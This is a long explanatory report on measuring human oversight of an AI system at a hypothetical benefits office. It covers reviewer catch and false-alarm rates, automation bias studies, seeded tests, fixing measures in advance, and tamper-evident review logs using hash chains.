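A d′ of zero means reviewers reject wrong and correct recommendations equally often. With a d′ of 1.67, a reviewer who saw one wrong and one correct recommendation side by side would pick out the wrong one about 88% of the time. This assumes both curves have the same bell shape and width, which the office can't check from a single pair of rates.

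A reviewer's d′ measures skill separately from strictness. If the office told its reviewers to be stricter, they might catch 85% of the wrong recommendations but reject 26% of the correct ones. Their d′ would still be 1.67, because they would be no better at telling the two apart. An override quota has much the same effect as telling reviewers to be stricter.

However, d′ should not replace the two rates. The language model that caught 99% of errors has a d′ of about 2.1, higher than the benefits office's, even though it also rejected 58% of correct recommendations. The office should publish all four counts so that readers can calculate d′ themselves. It could also ask reviewers to give a reason for each rejection. *Beyond Accuracy* separately counts the catches in which the overseer named the rule that the recommendation broke, so that a generally suspicious overseer gets no credit for a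 lucky rejection.

### Automation bias in experiments

A catch rate of 65% is higher than people achieved in some experiments, though the tasks differ too much to rank the results. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* treats a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in clinical work. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated, so these figures can't predict error rates in a real clinic, but they are evidence that expertise alone doesn't prevent automation bias.

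Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested 12 people with teaching experience who were rating educational videos. Participants first scored each video on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons, with a warning that it could be wrong, and recorded how far they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and analysed the 26 changes that a viewer could recognise as errors from the video. Given one of these errors and one correct score, participants would agree less with the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 88% calculated above for the benefits office. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers form their own judgement first, as these participants did, to guard against automation bias, so people who see the AI's answer first may do worse.

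Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, had more encouraging results. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (made-up statements) in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the model identified most of the hallucinations, and together they and the model made fewer errors overall. But if the count of hallucinations depends on what cardiologists reported, it may leave out any that nobody noticed.

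### Why seeded tests tend to flatter reviewers

A catch rate depends heavily on how hard the seeded errors are to catch. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another, a gap that hadn't appeared in the pilot. An office could therefore get a high catch rate by seeding only obvious errors, and its report would still be truthful.

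It is best to build seeded cases from mistakes the AI has actually made. Reviewers may find those harder to catch than errors a colleague has invented, particularly if they have read the AI's answer before forming a view. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this difference by dividing the miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on independently seeded ones. The benefits office's reviewers missed 35% of the seeded errors. If they missed 70% of the AI's real errors during full review, the ratio would be 2, and the seeded test would have shown only half their miss rate on real errors.

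Reviewers may also realise that a case is a test because it uses an outdated form, because a batch of odd claims arrives in the last week of the quarter, or because a colleague warns them. Participants in the programming experiment fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. One said they suspected a trap after seeing the results, so they checked more thoroughly. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but Pistillo and colleagues also conclude that seeded tests plausibly overstate detection in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

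The catch rate also depends on how common errors are, because people who search for something rare tend to miss more of it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, lists this low-prevalence effect among the limits of its own experiments. If errors were equally common in full review and bulk confirmation, the seeded cases would have raised the share of wrong recommendations in the full-review queue from 8% to about 13%. This may have made reviewers more alert to errors in real claims as well. That is good for claimants, but it means the office can't stop seeding and keep quoting the same catch rate. It could use fewer seeded cases, but the estimate would be less precise. With 50 wrong ones instead of 200, the margin of error would grow from about seven points to 13.

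Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends a different kind of test in a non-binding guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025). The provider builds a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and in staff training. In one of the guide's examples, which closely resembles the benefits office, the AI proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official must notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and supply the correct range.

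The guide restricts the mode to test environments, with data and cases like the real ones, because errors planted in the live system could lead to real mistakes. That concern is reasonable, but reviewers in a test environment are likely to know that they're being tested. An office that plants errors in its live queue needs a reliable way to block the resulting decisions before a payment or letter goes out, and it should test the block first. If it can't guarantee that the block will work, it should use a test environment, as the Spanish guide advises, and accept that the measured catch rate will probably be higher than the rate in live work. The guide also sets no sample size or pass mark, and it doesn't recommend that deployers count the correct outputs that reviewers reject.

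### Independent second review

A second reviewer who checks a sample of live claims can find the AI's real errors, without anyone having to invent errors for a test. The accuracy of the result depends on the second reviewer's judgement, so the method statement has to explain how that person decided the 400 cases.

How often the two reviewers agree is a poor measure of whether reviewers catch errors. The AI is right in about 92% of cases, so a reviewer who accepts everything would agree with a perfect second reviewer 92% of the time. An office can raise the figure further by showing the second reviewer the AI's recommendation or the original decision, or by dismissing disagreements as matters of opinion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* more usefully recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI, since rubber-stamping would show up in those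 cases.

The benefits office uses its re-review to estimate how many errors reviewers could have caught. The AI was wrong in 32 of the 400 re-reviewed cases, or 8%. If that sample is representative, about 960 of the 12,000 recommendations were wrong. Reviewers made 360 overrides, so even if every override corrected a real error, they caught only about 38% of the errors. Allowing for chance in a sample of 400, this ceiling could be anywhere from about 27% to 52%, which is still below the 65% from the seeded test.

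The gap exists mainly because the seeded test measured only full review, while reviewers confirmed three quarters of the live recommendations in bulk. If errors were equally common in both groups, about 720 of the 960 were among the bulk confirmations, and reviewers caught none of them. At a 65% catch rate, full review would have caught 156 of the other 240, or 16% of all errors. Reviewers could have caught 38%, the ceiling, only if full review contained at least 360 errors and every override was right. The share they actually caught is probably much lower.

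False alarms may be an even bigger problem. On the same assumptions, full review covered 2,760 correct recommendations, so a 10% false-alarm rate would mean 276 wrong rejections against 156 errors caught. Reviewers were right in 130 of their 150 rejections in the seeded test, but with the same skill they would be right in only about 36% of their rejections on live claims, where correct recommendations make up a much larger share. These assumptions imply 432 overrides and the office recorded 360, so at least one of them is wrong. Still, the office can't rule out that its reviewers introduce more errors than they remove, and it should also have a sample of the overrides re-reviewed.

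The office may reply that the claims it confirms in bulk are too easy to need a review. *Counting the Bandages* tests this kind of argument by requiring about 3/q audited cases with no errors, where q is the highest error rate at which skipping review is acceptable. If the office could tolerate an error rate of 1%, it would need to re-review about 300 bulk-confirmed cases and find no errors. That is unlikely, given the 32 errors in a mixed sample of 400. The office should also not describe all 12,000 decisions as human-reviewed. The ICO makes a similar distinction in recruitment, where a manager may carefully weigh up one candidate's profile and reject another with a click because of a low automated score. Only the first decision has meaningful human involvement, though both are part of the same process.

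Some decisions have no agreed right answer, which limits both seeded cases and second reviews. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects 30% of women and 40% of men, a ratio of 75%. The provider may treat any ratio below 80% as unfair, but the person overseeing the system may still judge the selection fair, and the law may require a different test. An office should therefore state which kinds of cases its catch rate covers, since it will probably have left out the contested ones.

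Errors found after review provide a further check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people found each defect during review, after review or once the output was in use. The benefits office could do this with little extra work for errors revealed by appeals and complaints. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that reviewers missed few errors.

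### Whether an outsider can verify the ability to override

Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the AI Act requires people to be able to override a system, but that a regulator can't verify this ability any better than a client can. Outsiders can observe only procedure, such as who was assigned and what training they had, which is a poor proxy for the ability. Bauer concludes that a provider can certify the ability only by accepting liability if oversight fails.

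Bauer's argument is convincing as a criticism of paperwork, but it goes too far. An auditor can give reviewers new cases, watch them decide and check that each rejection takes effect. Reviewers who reject wrong recommendations for the right reasons have shown that they can override the system, at least in cases of that kind. Bauer's own evidence supports this. In a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Researchers measured that failure from outside, so an auditor could in principle do the same.

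A test shows only what reviewers could do with those cases on that day. Bauer warns that the ability to override the AI decays when the AI is good and people rarely need to use it. A bad result is ambiguous, since reviewers may have had the skill to catch errors but not the time. It is much harder to establish what happened in a particular past decision. Laux and Ruschemeier say that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias, and that re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert testimony instead.

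### Checklists, tests and their costs

Langer and colleagues describe compliance testing as a continuum from simple checklists to empirical tests. With a checklist, an auditor might check whether the organisation has made reviewers aware of automation bias, trained them adequately and provided a stop button. Checklists are cheap, and auditors already know how to use them. But someone can always add more items, such as another skill or a maximum shift length, and specify them in finer detail. Even a complete checklist would not show whether reviewers detect errors.

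In an empirical test, the people responsible for oversight monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining the AI's output. These tests give direct evidence, but reliable conclusions often take several studies, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Small businesses may struggle to find out whether they comply.

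An organisation can combine seeded tests with a checklist, but it should reverse the order that Langer and colleagues suggest. It can routinely run a modest seeded test and turn to the checklist when the result is poor. A 65% catch rate doesn't show whether reviewers lacked time, training or authority, and a checklist is a good way to find out.

Routine testing also takes less work than a research study. The benefits office's 400 seeded cases added about 13% to the 3,000 full reviews its staff did, and the independent re-review took roughly as much work again. The office also has to write the seeded cases, and would be wise to pay a specialist to design the first round. If it can't do both exercises, it should probably keep the re-review, because the seeded test didn't cover the 9,000 recommendations that staff confirmed in bulk.

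## Fixing the measures before the results are known

If a supervisor asks the benefits office how often its reviewers override the AI, the office can give at least three correct answers from the same log. The 360 overrides are 3% of all 12,000 recommendations, or 12% of the 3,000 that reviewers fully reviewed. A manager later undid 60 of the overrides, and the remaining 300 are 2.5% of all recommendations.

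An office will prefer the 12% figure if it wants its reviewers to look vigilant, or 2.5% if it wants its AI to look reliable. Leaving out the 60 overrides would hide a manager who kept undoing good corrections, though it may seem reasonable to exclude them because they never changed what a claimant received.

A pass mark makes the temptation stronger. Suppose the office's pass mark is 80% of seeded errors caught. Its reviewers catch 130 of 200, or 65%, so the office fails. Then someone points out that two of the ten reviewers were "still in training" and drops them from the count. The other eight caught 128 of 160, exactly 80%.

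Each reviewer had 20 seeded errors, so the two trainees caught only 2 of their 40. If they were also deciding real claims, the 80% leaves out the reviewers who put claimants at the greatest risk. Stable reviewer codes would at least show that two people were missing. Excluding trainees can be legitimate, but there are 45 ways to drop two reviewers out of ten, and an office that has already seen the scores can look for a reason to drop whichever pair gives the result it wants. The office can't tailor its rule on trainees to the result if it writes the rule before anyone has a score.

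Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, in which the car hands control to the safety driver or the driver takes it. In July 2018, partway through a reporting period, Apple stopped reporting all disengagements and began reporting only "important" ones, which might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) put the new rate at one every 2,005 miles, compared with one every 1.1 miles on the full data. Because the measure changed, the difference between the two rates doesn't show that the cars improved, although Apple explained the change to the regulator and the narrower measure may well be better.

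### What clinical trials learned from registration

Medical researchers had this problem long before anyone was reviewing AI outputs. A clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, such as deaths, pain or days in hospital, and researchers can emphasise whichever turned out well. Even a single outcome can be defined in different ways, and the choice of definition can change the result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups, ranged from 0.23, a very large difference, to 0.94, almost none.

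The remedy was a public, time-stamped register where, before a trial starts, researchers list the outcomes they plan to measure. Anyone can then compare the plan with the published results. The law in the United States and several other places now requires registration.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Of 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the main ones a trial sets out to measure, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new. Prieto and colleagues put the share of trials with discrepancies at about a third in broad assessments. The COMPare figure is probably higher in part because it also counts secondary outcomes. A discrepancy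 isn't proof of bad faith, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't comment on motives.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two journals published none. One of them, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, but the comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

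Registration therefore makes switching detectable, but it achieves very little if nobody checks the benefits office's plan after it is deposited. An easy improvement would be to require the office's report to list each planned measure next to its result and mark any difference from the plan, so that the supervisor can check in minutes.

Plans can also be too vague. According to the *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, a guideline for trial protocols, many protocols don't adequately describe their primary outcomes or methods of analysis. An office that promises only to "monitor reviewer accuracy" can still choose which measure of accuracy to report after seeing the results.

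### A specimen plan for the benefits office

The plan has to settle nine things. The office could have finalized this version in December 2025, before the first seeded case entered the queue.

| What to fix | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Question | During full review, do reviewers detect wrong recommendations without rejecting too many correct ones? |
| Numerator | Catch rate: seeded wrong recommendations that reviewers changed or rejected. False-alarm rate: seeded correct recommendations that they changed or rejected |
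| Denominator | All 200 seeded wrong recommendations for the catch rate; all 200 seeded correct ones for the false-alarm rate |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2026, with one test and no repeats |
| Exclusions | No reviewers, including trainees. A seeded case drops out only if two people who haven't seen the reviewer's decision agree that the answer key is wrong; the office lists every such case |
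| Missing records | A seeded case with no recorded decision counts as a missed error or a false alarm; the office also reports how many there were |
| Pass mark | Catch rate of at least 80% and false-alarm rate of at most 15% |
| Analysis | All reviewers together; the observed rates decide the result; the office publishes the margin of error and a breakdown by reviewer code |
| If the office fails | It tells the supervisor within ten working days, and a second person checks every full review until the office passes a new test |

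Under this plan, the office passes on false alarms, with 10%, and fails on catches, with 65%. It can't drop the trainees.

The office should write down its reasons for the pass mark. Of the estimated 240 wrong recommendations in full review, reviewers would miss 48 at a catch rate of 80%, and 84 at 65%. Someone has to decide whether 48 wrong decisions a quarter is tolerable, preferably before the results are known. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, also includes a question about whether evaluators recorded the result they expected. If the office had recorded a prediction of 85%, it would have difficulty describing a result of 65% as normal.

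The choice of analysis can decide whether the office passes. A simple rule would require at least 160 catches out of 200 errors, but a team whose true catch rate was exactly 80% would fall short of that nearly half the time by chance alone. A stricter rule would require the whole margin of error to lie above 80%, which takes about 170 catches. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research, uses a similar rule, requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach a minimum improvement set in advance. Both rules are defensible, but an office that counted 165 catches before choosing between them could decide whether it passed.

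Missing records are easy to overlook. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, fixed 21 measures of their own research process in advance. They gave separate codes to data that should exist but don't, data that don't apply, data still pending and data that failed a check. They never replace a missing value with a zero or a one. They also treat a rate with a denominator of zero as "undefined", never 100%, which is worth copying because a reviewer who received no seeded errors doesn't have a perfect catch rate. The office's plan is deliberately harsher on missing values, because if missing decisions dropped out of the count, losing the record of a mistake would improve the score.

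Zhou and Yu's results also show how much the denominator matters. All 167 claims in their manuscript's register had evidence attached, but that figure alone would mislead a reader. Software applying criteria they had fixed beforehand found 398 sentences in the manuscript that looked like claims, and only 151 of those were in the register. An adjudicator examined 30 of the registered claims and found sufficient evidence for only 10.

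Each of their measures has a written "blind spot", which they must print wherever they report the result. The benefits office should add this requirement as a tenth entry. The office's blind spot is the 9,000 bulk confirmations, and fixing a measure in advance does not widen what it covers.

An office is most likely to leave the last row of the plan blank. The ICO suggests that organisations consider manual review when automated decisions fall below the accepted level, and that they agree how long a fallback will last while developers fix the problem. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), an AI research paper, went further by writing a conclusion in advance for every possible outcome and prohibiting any lowering of a threshold after seeing data. All three tests in the first stage failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage.

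Zhou and Yu report a case in which following the rule meant giving up more. The project they were observing failed its main test and, as its rule required, stopped the work and withdrew the claim the test was meant to support. This is encouraging, but the people who ran the project also ran the observation, and they wanted the rule to work. An office facing bad headlines may be less willing to follow its own rule, so the supervisor should hold a copy of what the office promised to do.

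### Proving when the office fixed the plan

The date on a computer file proves little, because the owner can change it. The simplest solution is to deposit the plan with the supervisor, who records when it arrived. The EU AI Act already has a similar procedure for providers who want to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*). The provider must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The provider must also register the test under a unique EU-wide number. These rules don't cover a deployer's routine tests of its reviewers, but a supervisor could borrow the procedure.

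A registry does the same job for many organisations at once and lets outsiders count the plans. The office can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, a short code calculated from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. This keeps the plan private until the test is over, which is useful if the text would help reviewers recognise seeded cases.

However, the office could publish the fingerprints of five different plans and later reveal only the one it passed. It should therefore number its plans and account for all of them.

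Repeated testing creates a similar problem. A team with a true catch rate of 75% has about a 6% chance of reaching 80% on 200 seeded errors. If the office ran the test every month for a year, it would have about a 50% chance of passing at least once, and it could report only a passing month. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* addresses this by counting every audit started, including unfinished ones, against an error allowance set beforehand.

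Dates can be hard to prove afterwards. Zhou and Yu wanted to establish the date from which their data would count, but at the fifth review the reviewers refused to confirm it because one marker in the version-control software hadn't stored its own creation time. They agreed on a date only at the seventh review, and everything the team had collected earlier permanently kept a lower status. A benefits office could settle most of this more simply, with an email to the supervisor in December.

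### Changing the plan openly

Plans sometimes need to change. The provider may update the AI in February, or a new law may change who qualifies for a benefit. The danger is that the old version of the plan disappears when the office edits it.

Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined the full registry edit history of 1,746 trials at German university medical centres and compared a random sample of 292 with the published papers. In 161 of the sampled trials (55%), the researchers had changed a primary outcome at some point, and the paper disclosed the change in only two. In 14% of the sample, the latest registry entry matched the paper, so the change was visible only in the edit history.

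The benefits office should keep every version of its measures available, with its date and the reason for the change. Zhou and Yu's amendment rules are a good model. Corrections of typing errors apply everywhere, but changes to a definition, a numerator or an inclusion rule apply only to future events. Nobody may make such changes after the observation period closes. Whoever proposes an amendment must declare whether they had seen the relevant results. If they had, the team reports the figure under both the old and new rules.

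In the benefits office, someone who proposed in April to exclude trainees would have to admit to having seen the scores. The office would then publish 65% and 80% side by side so readers could judge for themselves. Goldacre and colleagues similarly stated in their own paper that they had added two outcomes that weren't in their original plan.

### Who should set the measures

A supervisor gains little by demanding a figure without defining it properly, even if the usual argument for having the supervisor set the measure is that an organisation shouldn't define the test it has to pass. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had required disengagement reports since 2014, yet MacRumors noted that each company decided what counted as a disengagement. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) acknowledges that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis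 across companies".

The DMV has since dropped the measure. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. A test driver's takeover now counts only when it responds to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably.

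Some of the new measures leave little room for dispute. As proposed in February, a reportable braking event is one that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a public road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Whether a takeover followed a system failure is more open to interpretation. Stakeholders who commented on the draft asked for that measure, partly to avoid burdensome reporting. They may have been right, but the organisations a supervisor measures can also influence its choice of measure.

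The organisation's best argument is that it knows the work. The benefits office knows which claims are difficult, what mistakes its AI tends to make and when the queue is longest. Article 26 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, also leaves deployers free to decide how they carry out the provider's oversight measures. California's DMV took a similar approach to safety cases, the documents in which manufacturers argue that their vehicles are safe. It decided that no single overarching standard existed and asked manufacturers to explain which standards and methods they had used.

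A standard would make results comparable. If one office counts trainees and another doesn't, a supervisor can't tell which has the better reviewers. Article 15 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". This might cover catch rates, although the article is about the AI system and doesn't mention reviewers. Even with common definitions, an office with easier seeded cases would score higher, so the offices would also need to draw on a shared pool of cases.

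Dividing the job is probably the most workable arrangement. A standard should define the rates, the office should draft the plan, and the supervisor should approve the denominator, exclusions and pass mark before the period starts, because these are the entries the office could most easily skew in its own favour. Approval takes staff time, and a rule like the one in Article 60, which treats silence as consent, would limit delays. However, an overstretched supervisor might then approve everything by silence.

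### Whether fixed measures go stale or invite gaming

The worry about stale measures is fair, since California kept its disengagement reports for about 12 years. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a similar complaint about the COMPare project. They had learned that outcomes chosen in advance can be "suboptimal or wrong", and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT, the reporting guideline they used, allows researchers to change outcomes as long as they declare and explain the change.

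The objection that fixed measures become outdated mostly doesn't apply to the benefits office, because it fixes its measures for one quarter and they can't become very outdated in three months. The office could also give each measure an expiry date, so that someone has to decide to keep it. When it replaces a measure, it should calculate both the old and new versions for one period so that it can still track the trend.

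Gaming is harder to deal with, because once a target is published, managers know exactly which number to improve. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) mentions the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. The office could similarly improve its results by planting errors that are easy to catch, or by telling reviewers which week the test cases will arrive.

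Zhou and Yu had to write down how someone could inflate each measure, and they downgraded several measures for this reason before collecting any data. The benefits office's limit on false alarms already addresses one method, which is to reject more claims of every kind. Publishing the definition of each measure but keeping the test cases secret helps against the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies hold the test material for AI systems under controlled access. A supervisor or auditor could do the same for human reviewers by keeping a pool of seeded claims and choosing which ones enter the queue.

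Leaving the measure open would also allow gaming. An office that can pick its measure after seeing the results can report whichever number looks best, without coaching its reviewers or planting easy cases.

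## Dating the figures and protecting the records behind them

The benefits office specified what it will count in the plan it wrote in December. A supervisor who receives the result, a catch rate of 65%, still needs to know which weeks and which software version it covers, and whether anyone has altered the records since.

### The dates and versions a figure needs

Every figure needs three dates: the period it covers, the day the office extracted the data and the day of publication. The extraction date is the easiest to leave out, but it matters because records keep changing after a quarter ends. For example, a manager later undid 60 of the quarter's 360 overrides. If the database keeps only the latest state of each claim, an analyst who extracts the data on 1 April may count 360 overrides, while a colleague who runs the same query in June counts 300. The publication date shows how old the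 figure was when it came out. A first-quarter catch rate published in November may describe reviewers who have since left.

The office should also name the versions of the AI system, review screen and review rules that were in use. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim about an AI agent (software that carries out tasks largely on its own) can be checked only if it names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. Claims about reviewers need the same details, because a change in the software can change how well people review.

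Suppose the provider updated the review screen on 20 February and moved the claimant's income documents to a second tab. Reviewers caught 90 of 120 seeded errors (75%) before the update and 40 of 80 (50%) after it. The office's overall figure of 65% (130 of 200) doesn't describe their performance on either screen. It also depends on how many errors the office seeded before and after the update. If the office had seeded 80 before and 120 after, the same two catch rates would have produced an overall figure of 60%.

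A supervisor who relied on the 65% figure in April would overestimate the reviewers' current catch rate by 15 percentage points. The office should still publish that figure because the plan promised it, but should put the two separate rates and the date of the update next to it. It can calculate those rates only if each record includes a version number. The office would also be wise to add a rule to the plan that splits the figures at every version change. Otherwise, it could split them only when doing so makes the results look better.

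### What a usable review record contains

The log entry "approved by a human, 14:02" is too thin for any of this. A usable record of one review might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 004217 | Notice missing records |
| Output shown | 3 February 2026, 13:51:08, Central European Time | Calculate the review time |
| Decision made | 14:02:31 | Calculate the review time |
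| Record saved | 14:02:32 | Notice late entries |
| What the reviewer saw | "Refuse: income too high"; claim file, version 3 | Review the same case again |
| Decision | Overrode the refusal and approved the claim | Count overrides and catches |
| Reason | "Payslip is from a job that ended in November" | Tell a real catch from a lucky one |
| Versions | AI 4.2, screen 7, review rules of 1 January | Split the figures at an update |
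| Reviewer code | R07 | Compare reviewers without knowing their names |

Medicines regulators have asked for most of these fields for years. *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, gives the example of a laboratory result of "3.5", which means nothing without the unit, sample, analyst and date. The draft *Annex 11* from PIC/S, an international body of inspectors, covers computer systems in medicine manufacturing. It would require a log of who changed a value, when and why, with the old and new values. PIC/S opened the draft for comment in July 2025, and GMP-Publishing lists the final version for the last quarter of 2026.

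The draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is less demanding about reviewers. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technical association VDE, lists human intervention as one of three triggers for a log entry. Entries should include time stamps and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The rest of the summary mostly covers errors and how the system handles them, and it mentions no field for what the person saw.

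That field is the hardest to fill and probably the most valuable. If the AI revised its recommendation at 14:01, an approval that records only a claim number doesn't show which recommendation the reviewer approved. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent emails a document outside a firm after a user clicks "confirm" in a chat window. The firm's policy requires a prior approval that names the recipient and identifies the exact attachment. The server that should hold such approvals has none for this email, so the click doesn't satisfy the policy. Zhao concedes that even a proper approval would not show what the approver understood.

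### When something happened and when someone recorded it

The MHRA explains that many computer systems record the user's name and the time only when the user presses "save". A reviewer who decides ten claims during the morning and saves them at noon leaves ten decisions stamped 12:00. Bulk confirmation has the same effect on a larger scale, since one click gives every claim on the list the same time. That time is accurate for the click but doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on any claim. The MHRA advises organisations to save promptly and to avoid combining several steps into one save.

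System clocks also have to agree, or a decision can appear to come before the recommendation it was based on. PIC/S advises that each change to the system clock should have its own log entry, and that only an administrator with no part in the operational work should be able to change the clock.

Reasons need even more care than times. Suppose a claimant wins an appeal in May, and a manager then asks the reviewer to fill in the blank reason field for the February refusal. The reviewer now knows that the refusal was wrong, why the appeal succeeded and which explanation would look defensible. Even an honest reviewer may reconstruct a reason instead of remembering one. The late entry is therefore weak evidence of what the reviewer thought in February, though it may help the office understand the mistake.

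The office should add the late reason as a new entry with its own date and leave the original blank visible. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes this method for AI systems that do research, with each correction logged as a new event and the old claim left in place. A reason entered on the day can also be worthless. If the software requires one for every decision, reviewers may paste the same sentence hundreds of times, though an auditor can easily search for the repeated text.

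### How a hash chain reveals later changes

The office can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of its plan. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash.

A hash chain applies this to a log. The software calculates each record's code from the record's contents and the previous record's code, so every code depends on everything earlier in the log.

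A toy version of this uses three seeded cases, each with a wrong recommendation attached. Each record becomes a number made up of the case number followed by 1 if the reviewer rejected the recommendation or 0 if they accepted it. Adding the previous code to this number, multiplying the sum by 37 and keeping the last three digits gives the record's code.

| Case | Reviewer's decision | Record | Calculation | Code |
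|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Rejected | 411 | (411 + 0) × 37 = 15,207 | 207 |
| 42 | Accepted | 420 | (420 + 207) × 37 = 23,199 | 199 |
| 43 | Rejected | 431 | (431 + 199) × 37 = 23,310 | 310 |

Reviewers caught two of the three errors. On the day of the test, the office sends the final code, 310, to the supervisor.

Later, someone at the office changes case 42 to "rejected" to make the catch rate three out of three. The record is now 421, and its code should be 236 instead of 199. If the person leaves the old codes in place, an auditor who recalculates them finds the mismatch at case 42. If the person also recalculates the codes for cases 42 and 43, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in 679 instead of the 310 that the supervisor holds.

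Real systems use a much stronger calculation, because anyone working by hand could find a second set of records that ends in 310. Even with a strong hash, the office has to lodge the final code with someone else. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for protecting the records of AI-assisted work, acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage could recompute the entire chain after a change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly says that logs an organisation runs for itself may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

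One suitable outsider is a timestamping authority, which receives the code, adds the time and signs both. It never sees the records, so no claimant's data leaves the office. Under eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic signatures and similar services, a "qualified" timestamp also creates a legal presumption that the data are intact, according to *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents. A public blockchain can also timestamp the code. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) points out that an organisation can do without one if it keeps a signed log and periodically lodges its codes outside the organisation. For the benefits office, an automatic email to the supervisor every evening would probably be enough.

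### What a hash chain cannot reveal

A chain protects whatever the software wrote, including false entries. If a reviewer's login is used to approve a claim while the reviewer is on holiday, the chain preserves that false record. *AuditWeave* explicitly assumes honest recording. Even a truthful log is not enough, because according to *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), logging can support oversight but doesn't satisfy the legal duty by itself.

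The office can also rewrite the log before it lodges the code. If it lodges one code on 31 March, it has had three months to rewrite any of the quarter's entries. Lodging a code every evening cuts that time to a day and makes it easier to find where a change occurred.

Omitted events are the most serious problem. If the software never records a decision, the chain runs from the record before it to the record after it, and every code is still correct. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) notes that "a line never written leaves no gap in a chain". *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that completeness is not one of its goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can also verify completeness, but this can be true only of actions that must pass through the component that writes the log.

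### Finding the missing records

The MHRA suggests that laboratories issue numbered blank forms and account for all of them at the end, so that nobody can discard one and start again unnoticed. The benefits office can do the same if its claims system numbers each recommendation before a reviewer sees it. The review log for the quarter should then contain 12,400 numbers, 12,000 for live claims and 400 for seeded cases, and any gap needs an explanation.

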